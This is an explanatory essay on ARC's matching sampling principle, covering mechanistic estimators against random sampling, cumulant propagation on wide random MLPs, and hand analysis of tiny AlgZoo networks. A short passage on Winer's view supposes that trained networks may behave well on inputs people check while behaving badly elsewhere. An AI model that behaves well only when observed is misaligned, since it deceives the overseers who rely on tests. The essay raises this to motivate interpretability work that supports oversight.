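Gabriel Wu's estimator came very close to the true accuracy, but nothing in its design ensured that it would do better than three seconds of sampling. The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that, given suitable short advice about a network, a mechanistic estimate of the network's average output can always be at least as accurate as sampling at equal compute. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk on ARC's work, Hilton (2025) presented the principle as a possible formal definition of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how networks compute their outputs.

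Sampling is hard to beat even on problems unrelated to neural networks. Owen (2019), in *Comment*, attributes this partly to the central limit theorem, which makes the errors of averages predictable for almost any function, and partly to the quality of pseudorandom number generators.

### The statement

Let M be an architecture and θ a set of weights, so that M_θ is one particular network. It takes n bits and returns a number, and all 2^n inputs are equally likely. (This is less restrictive than it looks, because M can begin with a generator that turns random bits into, say, pictures of animals.) G is the estimator, π is the advice and ε is the tolerance. ARC's first version of the principle is that for every M there is a G, such that for every θ there is a π no longer than a constant times θ, such that for every ε > 0:

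1. G takes at most a constant times as long as 1/ε² runs of the network.
2. (G(θ, π, ε) − E[M_θ(x)])² ≤ ε² Var[M_θ(x)].
3. G is mechanistic.

Here E is the average over all inputs and Var is the variance. Sampling N inputs gives an expected squared error of Var/N, so the right-hand side of the second requirement is the expected squared error from sampling N = 1/ε² inputs. If ε is 0.01, G can take as long as 10,000 runs and has to be as accurate as sampling 10,000 inputs.

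A single estimator has to work for all possible weights of an architecture, including weights chosen to make the task difficult. The advice may depend on the weights but not on ε, so the same advice has to support both rough and precise estimates. The principle doesn't specify the size of either constant, so an estimator that takes a thousand times as long as sampling could in theory still satisfy it.

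ARC limits the length of the advice mainly because it wants to build the advice up during training, alongside the weights. It also argues that an object with far more structure than its own size would be an outrageous coincidence.

### When the advice contains the answer

The first version has an obvious loophole. The earlier network with 20 inputs, which outputs 1 when inputs 3, 8 and 15 are all 1, has weights that take 13,440 bits. The number of input combinations that give a 1 is between 0 and 1,048,576, so it fits in 21 bits. If the advice is that number, G can return the exact average without using the network. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained*, an outsider's guide to the principle, points out that it makes no difference how anyone got the number, even if it came from an oracle or a thousand years of computation.

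ARC's repair is to ask questions that the advice can't anticipate. The network now takes two inputs, a context c and the rest, x. Someone fixes the weights and the advice, then draws c at random, and G has to estimate the average over x for that particular c. The second requirement becomes

E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]],

where E_c is an average over contexts and E_x and Var_x are taken over x alone.

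In the example, let the context c be the first ten inputs and x the last ten. The average over x is ½ if inputs 3 and 8 are both 1, and 0 otherwise, so no single stored number is right for every context. The rule naming inputs 3, 8 and 15 still takes only about ten bits and gives the exact answer for all 1,024 contexts.

### Cheats that survive the repair

A table of answers can still fit within the length limit if there are few contexts. In the example, each answer is a count between 0 and 1,024, which takes 11 bits, so a table for all 1,024 contexts takes 11,264 bits, less than the weights take. With 100 bits of context, the table would need more than 10^30 entries and would exceed the length limit. The principle also covers architectures with long contexts, so nobody could establish it in general with tables. But a success on one network means little if its contexts are few enough to list.

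A single number can also do well when the answer hardly depends on the context. Suppose the output is 0 or 1 and its average is typically within one percentage point of 50% whatever the context. Always answering 50% has a mean squared error of about 0.0001. Averaging N sampled runs has a mean squared error of 0.25/N, so it takes 2,500 runs per context to do as well. Always answering 50% fails at finer tolerances, which is one reason the principle has to hold for every ε.

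Because the requirement averages over contexts, G can also meet it while being completely wrong about a few of them. At 10,000 runs with a variance of 0.25, the allowed mean squared error is 0.000025. An error of 1 on one context in a million adds only 0.000001 to G's mean squared error, even though sampling would have got that context right.

ARC can't close the gap by requiring accuracy for every c. The context c might be a program that the network runs on x. G would then have to estimate the average output of any program, using advice written before anyone chose the program.

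The simplest way to cheat is to sample. Sampling needs no advice and meets the requirements on time and error by definition, so only the third requirement excludes it.

### What "mechanistic" rules out

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Roughly, the estimator has to deduce the average from the network's structure, whereas sampling infers it from examples. ARC illustrates the difference with a network for which a simple argument suggests an average output of 0. The advice contains only this argument, but when the estimator runs the network on 100 inputs, it gets a 1 every time.

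Suppose a network that takes n-bit inputs is run on 100 of them and returns 1 each time. Sampling would estimate its average output as 1. A mechanistic estimator given only these runs as advice has to return 100/2^n, which is about 0.0001 for n = 20, because the runs determine 100 terms of the average and nothing in the advice connects them to the others. If the network does return 1 on every input, ARC believes that a short explanation of this exists, but the estimator can return 1 only after receiving that explanation. ARC had earlier asked for the same behaviour when estimating the sum of square-root digits, where each computed digit changes only its own term.

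This seems wrong, since anyone who had seen 100 ones in a row would bet on another. Mike Winer defends it in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a personal account of ARC's agenda, by arguing that training has heavily optimised the weights to look good to people, and quite possibly to fool them. A network that behaves well on every input people check could still behave badly on others.

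Winer's version of the rule is never to assume that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. It applies to parts of the network as well as to the whole. If two neurons are correlated on 100 random inputs, the estimator may not treat them as correlated in general. It also may not calculate the distribution of activations at layer 4 mechanistically, draw 100 samples from it, and rely on a correlation between later neurons seen in those samples.

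Winer exempts facts about the outside world from this rule and allows sampling for them, because nobody can deduce, for example, how often people ask a chatbot for homework help. Training also didn't shape people's questions to mislead anyone, unless somebody has tampered with the data.

As a rule of thumb, ARC suggests that a mechanistic estimator avoids random and pseudorandom sampling, but acknowledges that this isn't entirely correct. An estimator can avoid randomness and still treat a sample of inputs as representative. Sampling meets the error requirement on average over all possible lists of random inputs, so at least one list must do no worse than average. If that list is short enough to fit in the advice, an estimator can run the network on those inputs and average the results. Conversely, Winer lets a mechanistic estimator choose at random which inputs to examine, provided that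 it draws no conclusions about the rest.

### The parity of prime factors

Winer gives an example from number theory, which is to estimate the average of the Liouville function λ(i) over the whole numbers from 1 to 2³⁰ (about a billion). λ(i) is +1 if i has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 if it has an odd number. For example, λ(10) is +1 because 10 = 2 × 5, and λ(12) is −1 because 12 = 2 × 2 × 3.

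Both methods evaluate λ at m numbers and add up the results. Sampling divides the sum by m. The mechanistic estimator starts from the presumption that the two signs are equally common and that the values at different numbers are unrelated, so its initial estimate is 0. Each evaluated number then changes only its own term, which amounts to dividing the same sum by 2³⁰.

If the signs behave like coin tosses, the sum for m = 10,000 is typically about 100 in size. Sampling then returns about 0.01 or −0.01, and the mechanistic estimator returns a value of about 0.0000001 in size. The average of a billion coin tosses would be around 0.00003 in size. If the true average of λ is about that small, the mechanistic estimate is roughly 300 times closer to it than the sampling estimate is.

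Whether the average of λ is that small depends on the Riemann hypothesis. *Ergodicity of the Liouville system implies the Chowla conjecture* (2017) explains that the hypothesis is equivalent to the sums λ(1) + λ(2) + … + λ(n) growing more slowly than n^α for every α above ½. AI proved the hypothesis in November 2026, so for large ranges the average of λ is nearly as small as coin tosses would make it, although a growth rate doesn't give a figure for 2³⁰. The proof would fill more than 250,000 pages if written out for people, according to Garud (2026), in *KI soll berühmtestes Problem der Mathematik gelöst haben*, and Brumfiel (2026), in *The math community reacts to an AI-generated solution*, asks whether anyone will ever understand it. The mechanistic estimate didn't need the proof, because it rests on a presumption that nobody had to prove first.

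The Riemann hypothesis does not imply that the values are fully independent, although Winer writes that the presumption that they are unrelated would follow from it. The sequence +1, −1, +1, −1 and so on has sums that never exceed 1, far below the limit in the hypothesis, even though each value determines the next. *Higher uniformity of bounded multiplicative functions* gives a separate statement for this kind of randomness, Chowla's conjecture, under which λ is uncorrelated with shifted copies of itself.

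The values of λ are not actually independent. Doubling a number adds one prime factor, so λ(2i) is always −λ(i). An estimator that presumes independence would estimate that λ(i) and λ(2i) agree half the time, but they never do. The estimate of the overall average can still be accurate, because its error is the sum of the unevaluated terms divided by 2³⁰, and that sum can be small whether or not the terms are independent. To get the doubling case right, the estimator needs one line of advice, that λ(2i) = −λ(i). This fits ARC's expectation that when a presumption of independence goes wrong, somebody can point out why.

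### Why a gap should have an explanation

ARC's main argument for the principle concerns a circuit with 100 inputs. The simplest way to estimate the circuit's average output is to go gate by gate, treating the inputs to each gate as independent, which gives 0.5. The true average is about 0.49. If the 2^100 outputs were separate coin tosses, their average would almost certainly be within 10^−14 of 0.5, so something in the circuit must cause the gap.

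The gate-by-gate estimate can be wrong when different gates use the same inputs. For the circuit (x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃), it gives ¼ × ¼, or 1/16, but the true average is 1/8 because x₂ appears twice. Advice that identifies the shared input is enough to correct the estimate without running the circuit.

Or the output might depend on only the first ten inputs, with 502 of their 1,024 combinations happening to give a 1. That count is well within the normal range for 1,024 coin tosses, so it needs no further explanation. The advice only has to include the fact that the other 90 inputs don't matter. The estimator can then use its time to run all 1,024 combinations and find the 0.49. Detecting the difference from 0.5 by sampling takes about 10,000 runs.

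The advice supplies the structure, and the estimator's compute handles the rest. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) argues from history that there will always be structure to find. In essentially every case where a computational experiment surprised mathematicians or physicists, they eventually understood it well enough for their calculations to roughly match the result. He thinks the same is very likely true of neural networks, which he sees as more complex than other computational systems but not different in kind.

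The record is encouraging, but it can hardly count against the claim, because any unexplained result is treated as not yet explained. The circuit argument has a similar problem. ARC says that if an estimator still does worse than sampling when given its advice, the advice must be missing some structure. Without a separate test of whether the advice is complete, no failed estimator can refute the principle. Researchers can still test the principle on specific kinds of network, and for wide random networks ARC has an algorithm that matches sampling in experiments.

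### Why only match sampling

Although structure helps so much, ARC asks only that a mechanistic estimator match sampling. The circuit that depends on ten inputs shows why. Suppose its 1,024 relevant outputs are like coin tosses and there is time for m runs. The mechanistic estimator evaluates m combinations and counts each of the others as ½. Each unevaluated combination adds a variance of ¼ to a sum that the estimator divides by 1,024, so the expected squared error is (1,024 − m) / (4 × 1,024²). For sampling, it is about 1/(4m).

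| Runs | Squared error of sampling | Squared error of the mechanistic estimate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.025 | 0.00024 | 103 |
| 100 | 0.0025 | 0.00022 | 11 |
| 512 | 0.00049 | 0.00012 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 0.00025 | 0.0000057 | 44 |
| 1,024 | 0.00024 | 0 | – |

With very few runs, the mechanistic estimate is more accurate than sampling because ½ was already a good guess. With 1,024 runs, the mechanistic estimate is exact. In between, its advantage falls to a factor of four, and the principle ignores constant factors in running time. ARC expects most problems to have a similar middle range, where there is enough compute to work through much of the unstructured randomness but not all of it. A rule that covers every network and every tolerance therefore can't guarantee much more than matching sampling.

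For rare events, matching the squared error of sampling shows almost nothing about how good an explanation is. If an output occurs on one input in a billion, always estimating its probability as 0 gives a squared error of 10^−18, while sampling with a million runs gives an expected squared error of 10^−15. The estimate of 0 has a thousandth of the error, but it is no use to anyone who wants to know whether the event can happen.

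ARC expects that an estimator that matches sampling on every network would beat sampling by a wide margin on trained networks, because trained networks have a lot of structure. This is a reasonable hope, but the principle doesn't imply it, since an estimator could match sampling on every network without beating it on trained ones.

### Cleverer ways to sample

A reader of ARC's post objected that the benchmark was too easy, because plain averaging over random inputs is the simplest sampling method and statisticians have better ones. Importance sampling, for example, draws more often from the inputs that matter most, then reweights the results to correct for this.

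Eric Neyman, who wrote the post, replied that a mechanistic estimator should beat those methods too. They do better than plain sampling because they exploit structure in the function, and a mechanistic estimator can exploit the same structure. Neyman also had a neat argument that this nearly follows from the principle:

1. Take any unbiased sampling method, however sophisticated. It uses some random bits r and returns an estimate of the network's average output.
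2. Treat the whole method as a new architecture whose input is r. Its average output is the same as the network's.
3. Apply the principle to the new architecture with ε = 1. There must be a mechanistic estimator that takes about as long as one run of the sampling method and has a squared error no larger than that method's variance.

Neyman says "nearly" because each sampling method gives a new architecture, and the principle allows a different estimator for each architecture. He wants one estimator that works for all of them.

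The argument assumes the principle, so it gives no new reason to believe it. It does show how strong the principle is, since ARC is betting against every unbiased sampling method, including those not yet invented. The reader accepted that removing randomness is often a good idea, but replied that the gain then comes from using structure, whether or not the method samples. That seems right for accuracy, but ARC excludes sampling altogether because it worries about networks that only look good on the inputs people try.

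### Advice as a short program

In one special case of the principle, the architecture is a general-purpose computer and the weights are a program, which is stopped after a million steps. If the principle holds here, a single estimator can estimate the average output of any such program, given advice at most a constant times as long as the program. ARC points out that this case would imply all the others, because any network can be rewritten as a program only slightly longer than its weights.

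It also suggests what the advice might be. A program is efficiently compressible if a much shorter program can rebuild it quickly. ARC wants to find an estimator that needs no advice for programs that aren't efficiently compressible, and to use a compressed version of the program as the advice for those that are. ARC hopes that any structure that could mislead the estimator would also allow a shorter description. If so, description length and accuracy at equal compute would be much more closely related than they look, provided that decompression is fast.

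Speed matters because the shortest description of a trained network may be useless for estimating anything. Winer gives the example of AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself. A short program containing the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed determines all its weights, but running it means repeating the entire training. Winer suspects that good advice would be a series of programs, each longer and faster than the one before. He calls these thoughts half-baked and says that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type.

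### Advice that nobody knows how to find

The principle is that good advice exists, but it doesn't include a method for finding it. ARC acknowledges that this version isn't very useful, and has a second one in which an algorithm must find the advice during training. Christiano is confident that explanations exist, but puts the chance that finding them is tractable below 50%.

In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, doubts that anyone can say what the advice should cover. He argues that some facts about a network have no real explanation, such as that "Obama" tends to follow "Barack". Once researchers accept some regularities as brute facts, they need a way to avoid accepting "the model behaves nicely when asked" as one too. An explanation of limited length also has to leave things out, and Matolcsi saw no good way to decide which.

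Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC had changed its position. It now wants to explain everything in a purely computational system and to accept brute facts only about data that comes from outside it. For instance, a mechanistic estimate should predict how much less likely a chess program is to win after losing its queen, more accurately than playing out a set of games would. One piece of advice about as long as the weights should be enough to answer typical questions about the network, so nobody has to choose what the advice covers. The estimator should handle unstructured details with its own compute. A very specific question that takes n bits to state may require another n bits of advice.

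This clearly answers the worry about limited room, and it makes the programme much more ambitious. Christiano says ARC can't yet explain even the simplest networks to this standard. A commenter on *A Bird's Eye View of ARC's Research*, an earlier overview, liked ARC's ideas but wanted a less ambitious programme that would improve and test the assumptions behind existing analyses instead of aiming at a universal theory. ARC replied that this was probably the best critique of its agenda so far.

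### Advice that nobody can check

The principle does not require G to check that its advice is true, so false advice can make G's estimate arbitrarily bad. This is a large change from ARC's earlier plan, which assumed a verifier for explanations, and from compact proofs, where the program returns a valid bound whatever explanation it receives.

ARC accepts this because some true advice would take a lot of compute to check. Suppose each setting of 100 bits of weights gives a random function from 20 input bits to 0 or 1, and someone searches all 2^100 settings for the function whose average is furthest from 50%. That average will be about 11 or 12 standard deviations from 50%, near 50.6% or 49.4%. The function has no structure that explains its average, which is extreme only because someone selected for it, and G would have to repeat much of the search to confirm that. So the advice has to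 state that the function's average is unusually high or low, and G has to use that without checking it.

That is uncomfortably close to advice that contains the answer. ARC concedes some tension with its earlier statement that advice should describe structure and leave randomness to the estimator. Its refined rule lets the advice include an unlikely coincidence if it resulted from how someone selected the weights, but not if it arose by chance. Applying this rule requires knowing how the weights were produced.

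ARC considered a version with checkable advice. It would allow G more time, by a factor equal to the size of the weights. In the example with random functions, that is just enough time for G to detect the bad luck on its own. For the small network with 13,440 bits of weights, G would get 13,440 times the compute of sampling. For a model with a trillion weights, the factor would be at least a trillion, and ARC doesn't expect anyone to be able to supply that much compute.

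Its other defence of unchecked advice applies only when a known algorithm writes the advice during training. If someone has proved that the algorithm's advice leads to accurate estimates on average over training runs, G does not need to check each piece of advice. The main form of the principle has no such algorithm, so anyone who receives advice from an unknown source has only the source's claim that the advice is good.

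## Estimating wide random networks without sampling

A network with random weights has no learned structure for advice to point out, so it needs no advice and is the easiest place to test the matching sampling principle. Wu and colleagues found an algorithm that estimates the average output of a wide random MLP from its weights alone, and it is often more accurate than sampling at equal compute. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the random case to the base case of a proof by induction, since every network starts training with random weights.

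The networks have n inputs, n outputs and n neurons in each hidden layer. Each weight is drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 2/n. The inputs are also Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance 1. The task is to estimate the average output of one particular network over all inputs. By symmetry, every output averages 0 across all random networks, but the average for a single network can differ from 0. In a wide network with one hidden layer, always answering 0 is about as accurate as running the network on two random inputs and averaging the results.

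The algorithm is a form of cumulant propagation, which ARC proposed in 2022. Cumulants are numbers that summarise a distribution. First-order cumulants are means, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. Higher-order cumulants measure features that means and covariances miss, such as skew and dependence among three or more quantities, and are all zero for a Gaussian distribution.

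### One neuron by hand

Suppose a ReLU neuron receives a standard normal input. Half the time the input is negative and the output is 0. The average output is 1/√(2π), or 0.399. The average squared output is ½, so the variance is 0.5 − 0.399², or 0.341. The third cumulant, which is the average cubed deviation from the mean, is 0.326.

Now suppose that a neuron in the next layer receives only this output, with a weight of 1. Its input is never negative, so ReLU leaves it unchanged and the average is still 0.399. If we kept only the mean and variance and treated the input as Gaussian, the estimated average would be 0.485, which is 22% too high. This is because a Gaussian with mean 0.399 and variance 0.341 is negative about a quarter of the time, and ReLU would replace those values with 0. Correcting for the third cumulant lowers the estimate to 0.450, and also correcting for the fourth lowers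 it to 0.440.

The Gaussian approximation is much more accurate when a neuron has many inputs, because of the central limit theorem, so the method suits wide networks. Suppose the second neuron adds up 256 independent outputs like the one above, with weights of equal size, 136 positive and 120 negative. The sum is still not exactly Gaussian, but the skews of the separate inputs largely cancel. Treating the sum as Gaussian makes the estimated average output only about 0.04% too high.

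### From layer to layer

The algorithm tracks cumulants up to some highest order K. It works as follows:

1. It starts with the inputs, which have mean 0, variance 1 and no other cumulants.
2. It passes the cumulants through the weights. This step is exact: the mean of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the means, and similar rules hold for the higher orders.
3. It passes them through the activation function, using a polynomial approximation and dropping terms that are small in a wide network.
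4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 for each hidden layer, passes the result through the last set of weights, and returns the estimated means of the outputs.

The polynomials in step 3 are Hermite polynomials, which begin 1, z, z² − 1 and z³ − 3z. If z is standard normal, they are uncorrelated with one another, so cutting the series off at any point leaves the best polynomial of that degree in terms of mean squared error. For ReLU the series begins

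ReLU(z) ≈ 0.399 + 0.5z + 0.199(z² − 1).

These three terms account for 97% of the output's variance. The algorithm uses a separate expansion for each neuron, centred on that neuron's estimated mean and variance.

The same coefficients show how two neurons' outputs are related. If their inputs are standard normal with covariance c, the covariance of their outputs is

0.5²c + ½(0.399)²c² + …

With c = 0.1, the first term gives 0.0250 and the exact answer is 0.0258. Covariances between different neurons are typically of order 1/√n, so the later terms matter less as the network gets wider, and the algorithm can drop them.

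This shortcut fails when a neuron is paired with itself. The covariance is then the neuron's variance, so c = 1, and the first term gives 0.25 instead of the correct 0.341. Widening the network doesn't reduce this error. The algorithm therefore calculates variances separately, and also gives special treatment to any higher cumulant in which the same neuron appears more than once. When K is odd, it also keeps one number to summarise the next-order cumulants in which neurons appear in pairs, because these are too large to ignore.

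Wu and colleagues tested a version without these two corrections. Its error stopped falling as the networks got wider, so it could no longer compete with sampling. Researchers have passed means and variances through networks analytically since at least 1999, and the overall scheme was four years old. But ARC says it found the corrections only because it had made beating sampling its goal, which is a point in favour of the benchmark. Both versions describe how a network transforms its inputs in much the same way, and someone judging them by plausibility could easily have wrongly accepted the one without the corrections.

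### The theorems

Tracking more cumulants reduces the error but takes longer. The table shows how the error and the running time depend on the width n when the depth is fixed, ignoring constant factors.

| Highest order K | Mean squared error | Time for the algorithm | Time for sampling to match it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/n | n² | n³ |
| 2 | 1/n² | n³ | n⁴ |
| 3 | 1/n³ | n³ | n⁵ |
| 4 | 1/n⁴ | n⁴ | n⁶ |

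The times for K = 3 and K = 4 are for a "factorized" version of the algorithm. In a network of width n, the third-order cumulants fill an n × n × n array, which has 16.8 million entries when n = 256, and multiplying it by the weights takes time of order n⁴. The factorized version stores the array as a sum of products of shorter lists, which gives the same answer in time of order n³. The number of lists grows with every layer, so its running time grows with the square of the depth.

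The paper proves two theorems. Both assume a fixed depth, independent Gaussian weights, polynomial activation functions and a tolerance ε that shrinks no faster than some fixed power of 1/n.

- The basic algorithm reaches a mean squared error of order ε² in time of order n²/ε², which is the same as for sampling.
- If ε² is at most of order 1/n², the factorized algorithm reaches the same error in time of order n/ε², which is n times faster than sampling.

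The extra condition is needed because K must be a whole number. For an error slightly below 1/n, K = 1 is not enough, and K = 2 takes time n³, roughly as long as sampling. Once the tolerance reaches 1/n², rounding K up can no longer eliminate the whole advantage over sampling.

The theorems concern the average error over random weights, so they don't rule out a large error on some networks. They also leave out constant factors, so they don't guarantee any specific error at a particular width. They don't cover the networks in the main experiments, which use ReLU, because ReLU isn't a polynomial. Wu and colleagues believe that more work would extend the proofs to ReLU.

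Depth is the main weakness of mechanistic estimates. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error grows in proportion to (L/n)^K, where L is the number of hidden layers, and their measurements roughly agree. Sampling error doesn't grow with depth. Nobody knows whether a mechanistic estimate can match sampling when depth grows along with width, or when the width stays fixed and the tolerance goes to zero.

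### Experiments

Wu and colleagues tested ReLU networks of up to 256 neurons per layer, with 2 to 12 hidden layers and K from 1 to 4. To get reference values, they ran each network on 2³⁴ random inputs, or about 17 billion. (With a single hidden layer there is nothing to test, because the algorithm is exact.)

At width 256 with 2 hidden layers, the factorized versions had about a thousandth of sampling's mean squared error at the same number of FLOPs. With 4 hidden layers, their error was roughly 10 to 100 times lower than sampling's. With 8, sampling had the lower error once the algorithm tracked fourth-order cumulants. This fits the conjecture about depth, under which going from 4 layers to 8 multiplies the error at K = 4 by 16. In narrow networks, tracking more cumulants sometimes made the estimates worse. Results with GELU and tanh activations were similar to those with ReLU. For rare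 events, the advantage over sampling grew as the events became rarer.

The paper also tests quasi-Monte Carlo, which chooses inputs that cover the space more evenly than random ones. It improved on plain sampling by up to a factor of 10, much less than the algorithm's improvement with 2 hidden layers.

The FLOP counts leave out some redundant work. Arrays of cumulants are symmetric, so most of their entries are copies of others, and the existing code calculates the copies too. For the basic version at K = 4, the count for the largest step is only about 5/32 of the FLOPs that the code performs for it. When compared by running time on current hardware, the algorithm still beat sampling with 2 hidden layers, but ARC says it often loses.

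The estimates change smoothly with the weights, so they can also be used for training. Wu and colleagues trained a network 8 neurons wide to imitate a random one 16 neurons wide. At each step, they propagated means and covariances to estimate the average squared difference between the two outputs, then adjusted the smaller network to reduce it. The smaller network learned, but ordinary training on batches of 36 random inputs was slightly more efficient at about the same compute per step.

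One likely reason is that the small network stopped being random as soon as training began. Another is that sampling errors differ from step to step and tend to cancel, whereas an error in the algorithm's estimate can push the weights the same way at every step. Two estimators with equal mean squared error can therefore differ in how useful they are for training.

### Random products

The same approach works on some problems that don't look like neural networks. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* covers quantities of the form

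average over x of F(c₁, x) × F(c₂, x) × … × F(c_k, x),

where the c's are random and known to the estimator. Three examples are:

- **Halfspaces.** Each c is a random direction, and F is 1 if x lies on its side of a plane through the origin and 0 otherwise. The average is the probability that x is on the right side of all k planes.
- **#3-SAT.** Each c is a random condition on three yes-or-no variables that rules out one of their eight combinations. The average is the share of all assignments that meet every condition.
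- **Permanents.** Given a grid of random 0s and 1s, x is a random way of choosing one entry from each row and each column. The average is the probability that every chosen entry is 1.

With two halfspaces, treating the conditions as independent gives a probability of ½ × ½, or 0.25, that both hold. If the two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.1, the exact probability is 0.266. With many halfspaces there are many such corrections, and computing them all would take far too long.

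ARC's estimator multiplies in one factor at a time and simplifies the running product after each step. For halfspaces, it replaces the product with its best low-degree polynomial approximation. The remaining factors are random, but their distribution is known, so the estimator can keep the parts of the product that are likely to affect the final average and discard the rest. Cumulant propagation follows the same pattern, with layers in place of factors.

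For halfspaces and #3-SAT, ARC's method roughly matches or beats sampling, up to logarithmic factors. It is further behind for permanents of matrices with entries 0 and 1. If the entries are 1 and −1, matching sampling is trivial because the terms are uncorrelated. These results come from working notes and an interim update and are less developed than the work on MLPs, but they suggest that the method doesn't depend on ReLU layers.

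### An explanation with no advice

By ARC's standard, the result on random MLPs is a complete success for the widths and depths where it holds. But nobody learns anything surprising about a particular network from it, because the estimator only combines general facts about wide random networks with arithmetic on the weights.

The result looks very different if the explanation is scored by length. The advice takes 0 bits, but writing out the quantities the estimator works with would produce a description several times longer than the network. A layer of 256 neurons has about 2.8 million distinct third-order cumulants, while the whole network, with four hidden layers, has only 327,680 weights. The matching sampling principle doesn't count the cumulants, because the estimator calculates them itself.

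Beating sampling on a random network shows that a function's average can be easier to deduce than to measure by sampling, even when the function is irregular and has hundreds of inputs. It isn't evidence that anyone has found structure in the network.

A reader of *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* worried that an algorithm with no theoretical basis could also score well, for example by adding up the constants in a network's last layer. The general worry is reasonable, although that particular rule would fail here because these networks have no such constants, so its estimate would always be 0. ARC replied that it would expect to extract useful insights from any algorithm with very low error for its compute, but that this remained to be seen.

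Random networks also provide a baseline for trained ones. Winer of ARC takes it as a sign of structure when the estimate that works for random networks is many standard deviations off for a trained network, but the error doesn't show what the structure is.

### Why trained networks are harder

The algorithm can drop higher cumulants because random weights combine a neuron's inputs without regard to how those inputs are related. Training, however, can give one input nearly all the weight, which makes the Gaussian approximation as poor as in the example with a single input. It can also create relationships among many neurons at once.

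For example, suppose ten neurons each output 0 or 1 equally often. Any nine of them are independent, but after training the number of 1s among the ten is always even. Of the cumulants that include each neuron at most once, only the tenth-order one shows this dependence. If a later part of the network checks whether the number of 1s is even, the check always succeeds, but an estimator that stops at fourth order would predict that it succeeds only half the time. Tracking every tenth-order cumulant is impractical because there are about 2.8 × 10¹⁷ ways to choose ten neurons out of 256, but specifying which ten matter takes only 58 bits.

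ARC suspects that advice could specify which higher-order cumulants to track, with an update after each training step. This update would be the inductive step after the base case. In one version of ARC's compression idea, the advice would describe a more structured distribution from which the trained weights look like a random draw, though ARC doesn't think this works exactly as stated.

In *Competing with sampling*, ARC considers the simplest trained case, a network with one very wide hidden layer in which the first set of weights is random and only the second is trained. ARC doesn't expect cumulant propagation to work even here, because the largest cumulants may no longer be the low-order ones. It proposes instead to treat everything before the final activation function as one large polynomial in the inputs, and to give the estimator the polynomial's coefficients as advice. The coefficients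 fit within the length limit if the hidden layer is wide enough, and ARC believes an algorithm could learn them alongside the weights. The estimator then has to sum an infinite series built from the coefficients. In 2025 ARC could do this by brute force when the hidden layer was enormous compared with the input, but it was still looking for a fast enough method for layers that were only large.

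## Two measures applied to the same tiny networks

Nobody can yet run cumulant propagation reliably on trained networks, but people can analyze a small enough trained network by hand. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released AlgZoo, a set of recurrent networks and transformers with between 8 and 1,408 weights, each trained on a simple task. ARC had studied three of them closely and judged its explanations by both surprise accounting and squared error at equal compute, so the two measures can be compared on the same networks.

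All three networks find the position of the second-largest number in a list. For the list 0.3, −1.1, 2.0, 0.9, the right answer is "fourth". The numbers are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Accuracy is the share of lists for which the network gives the right position.

A recurrent network reads its list one number at a time. Between numbers it keeps a hidden state, which is one value per neuron, all starting at 0. At each step it computes

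new state = ReLU(W × old state + v × next number),

where W is a grid of weights and v is a list of weights. After the last number, another grid turns the state into one score per position, and the position with the highest score is the answer. The network uses the same weights at every step, so it needs very few of them. Two neurons that read two numbers need 2 + 4 + 4 = 10 weights. Four neurons and three numbers need 32, and 16 neurons and ten numbers need 432.

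### Ten weights

With only two numbers, x and then y, the second-largest is the smaller one. The trained network gets about one pair in 13,000 wrong.

ARC begins by rescaling the neurons. Doubling everything that goes into a ReLU neuron and halving everything that comes out leaves the network's answers unchanged, so one can rescale until each neuron receives the next number with a weight of exactly +1 or −1. Call the values of the two neurons a and b. Reading a number z then changes them to

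a = ReLU(z − p × old a + q × old b),

b = ReLU(−z + r × old a − s × old b).

In the trained network, p and s are between 0 and 1, while q and r are at least 1. Subtracting the first position's score from the second's gives D = B × b − A × a, where A and B are positive. The network answers "second" when D is positive, so D should be positive when x is larger than y and negative otherwise.

If x is positive, reading it gives a = x and b = 0. If x is negative, it gives a = 0 and b = −x. After y, one neuron or both are above zero, which leaves six cases:

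| Sign of x | Where y lies | Neurons above zero | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | below px | b | B(rx − y) |
| Positive | between px and rx | both | (Ap + Br)x − (A + B)y |
| Positive | above rx | a | A(px − y) |
| Negative | below qx | b | B(sx − y) |
| Negative | between qx and sx | both | (Aq + Bs)x − (A + B)y |
| Negative | above sx | a | A(qx − y) |

When only one neuron is above zero, D always has the right sign. In the first row, for example, y is less than px and therefore less than x, and rx − y is positive. In the two rows where both neurons are above zero, D has the right sign everywhere only if the coefficients of x and y are equal in size, which would make D a multiple of x − y. In the trained network, their sizes agree to within about 1 part in 2,048 (2¹¹).

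The error rate follows from that one number. The network should change its answer along the line y = x, but it changes it along a line whose slope is off by about 1/2,048. Near a slope of 1, this tilts the line by half as much, or 1/4,096 of a radian. There is one thin wedge of wrong answers for positive x and another for negative x, which add up to 1/2,048 of a radian. Pairs of independent normal numbers are equally likely to point in every direction, so the share of wrong answers is that angle divided by the full circle:

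1 / (2π × 2,048) ≈ 1 / 13,000,

very close to the rate that ARC measured by running the network.

The analysis also shows that setting p, q, r and s all to 1 makes D a multiple of x − y in every case. ARC used this to build a network by hand that is never wrong.

### Forty bits

ARC's tally of the surprise in this explanation has three parts:

- The signs of all ten weights, and whether p, q, r and s are above or below 1, add 14 bits.
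- Which coefficient is larger in each of the four cases with one neuron adds 4 bits.
- The two near-equalities add 11 bits each, because a match to 1 part in 2¹¹ is a one-in-2¹¹ coincidence.

The total is 40 bits, since rescaling the neurons and deriving the table add nothing, and almost no surprise remains once the explanation is given. ARC argues that this is a full understanding because training probably had to push those coefficients together to reach such a low error rate, so there were plausibly about 40 bits of optimization too.

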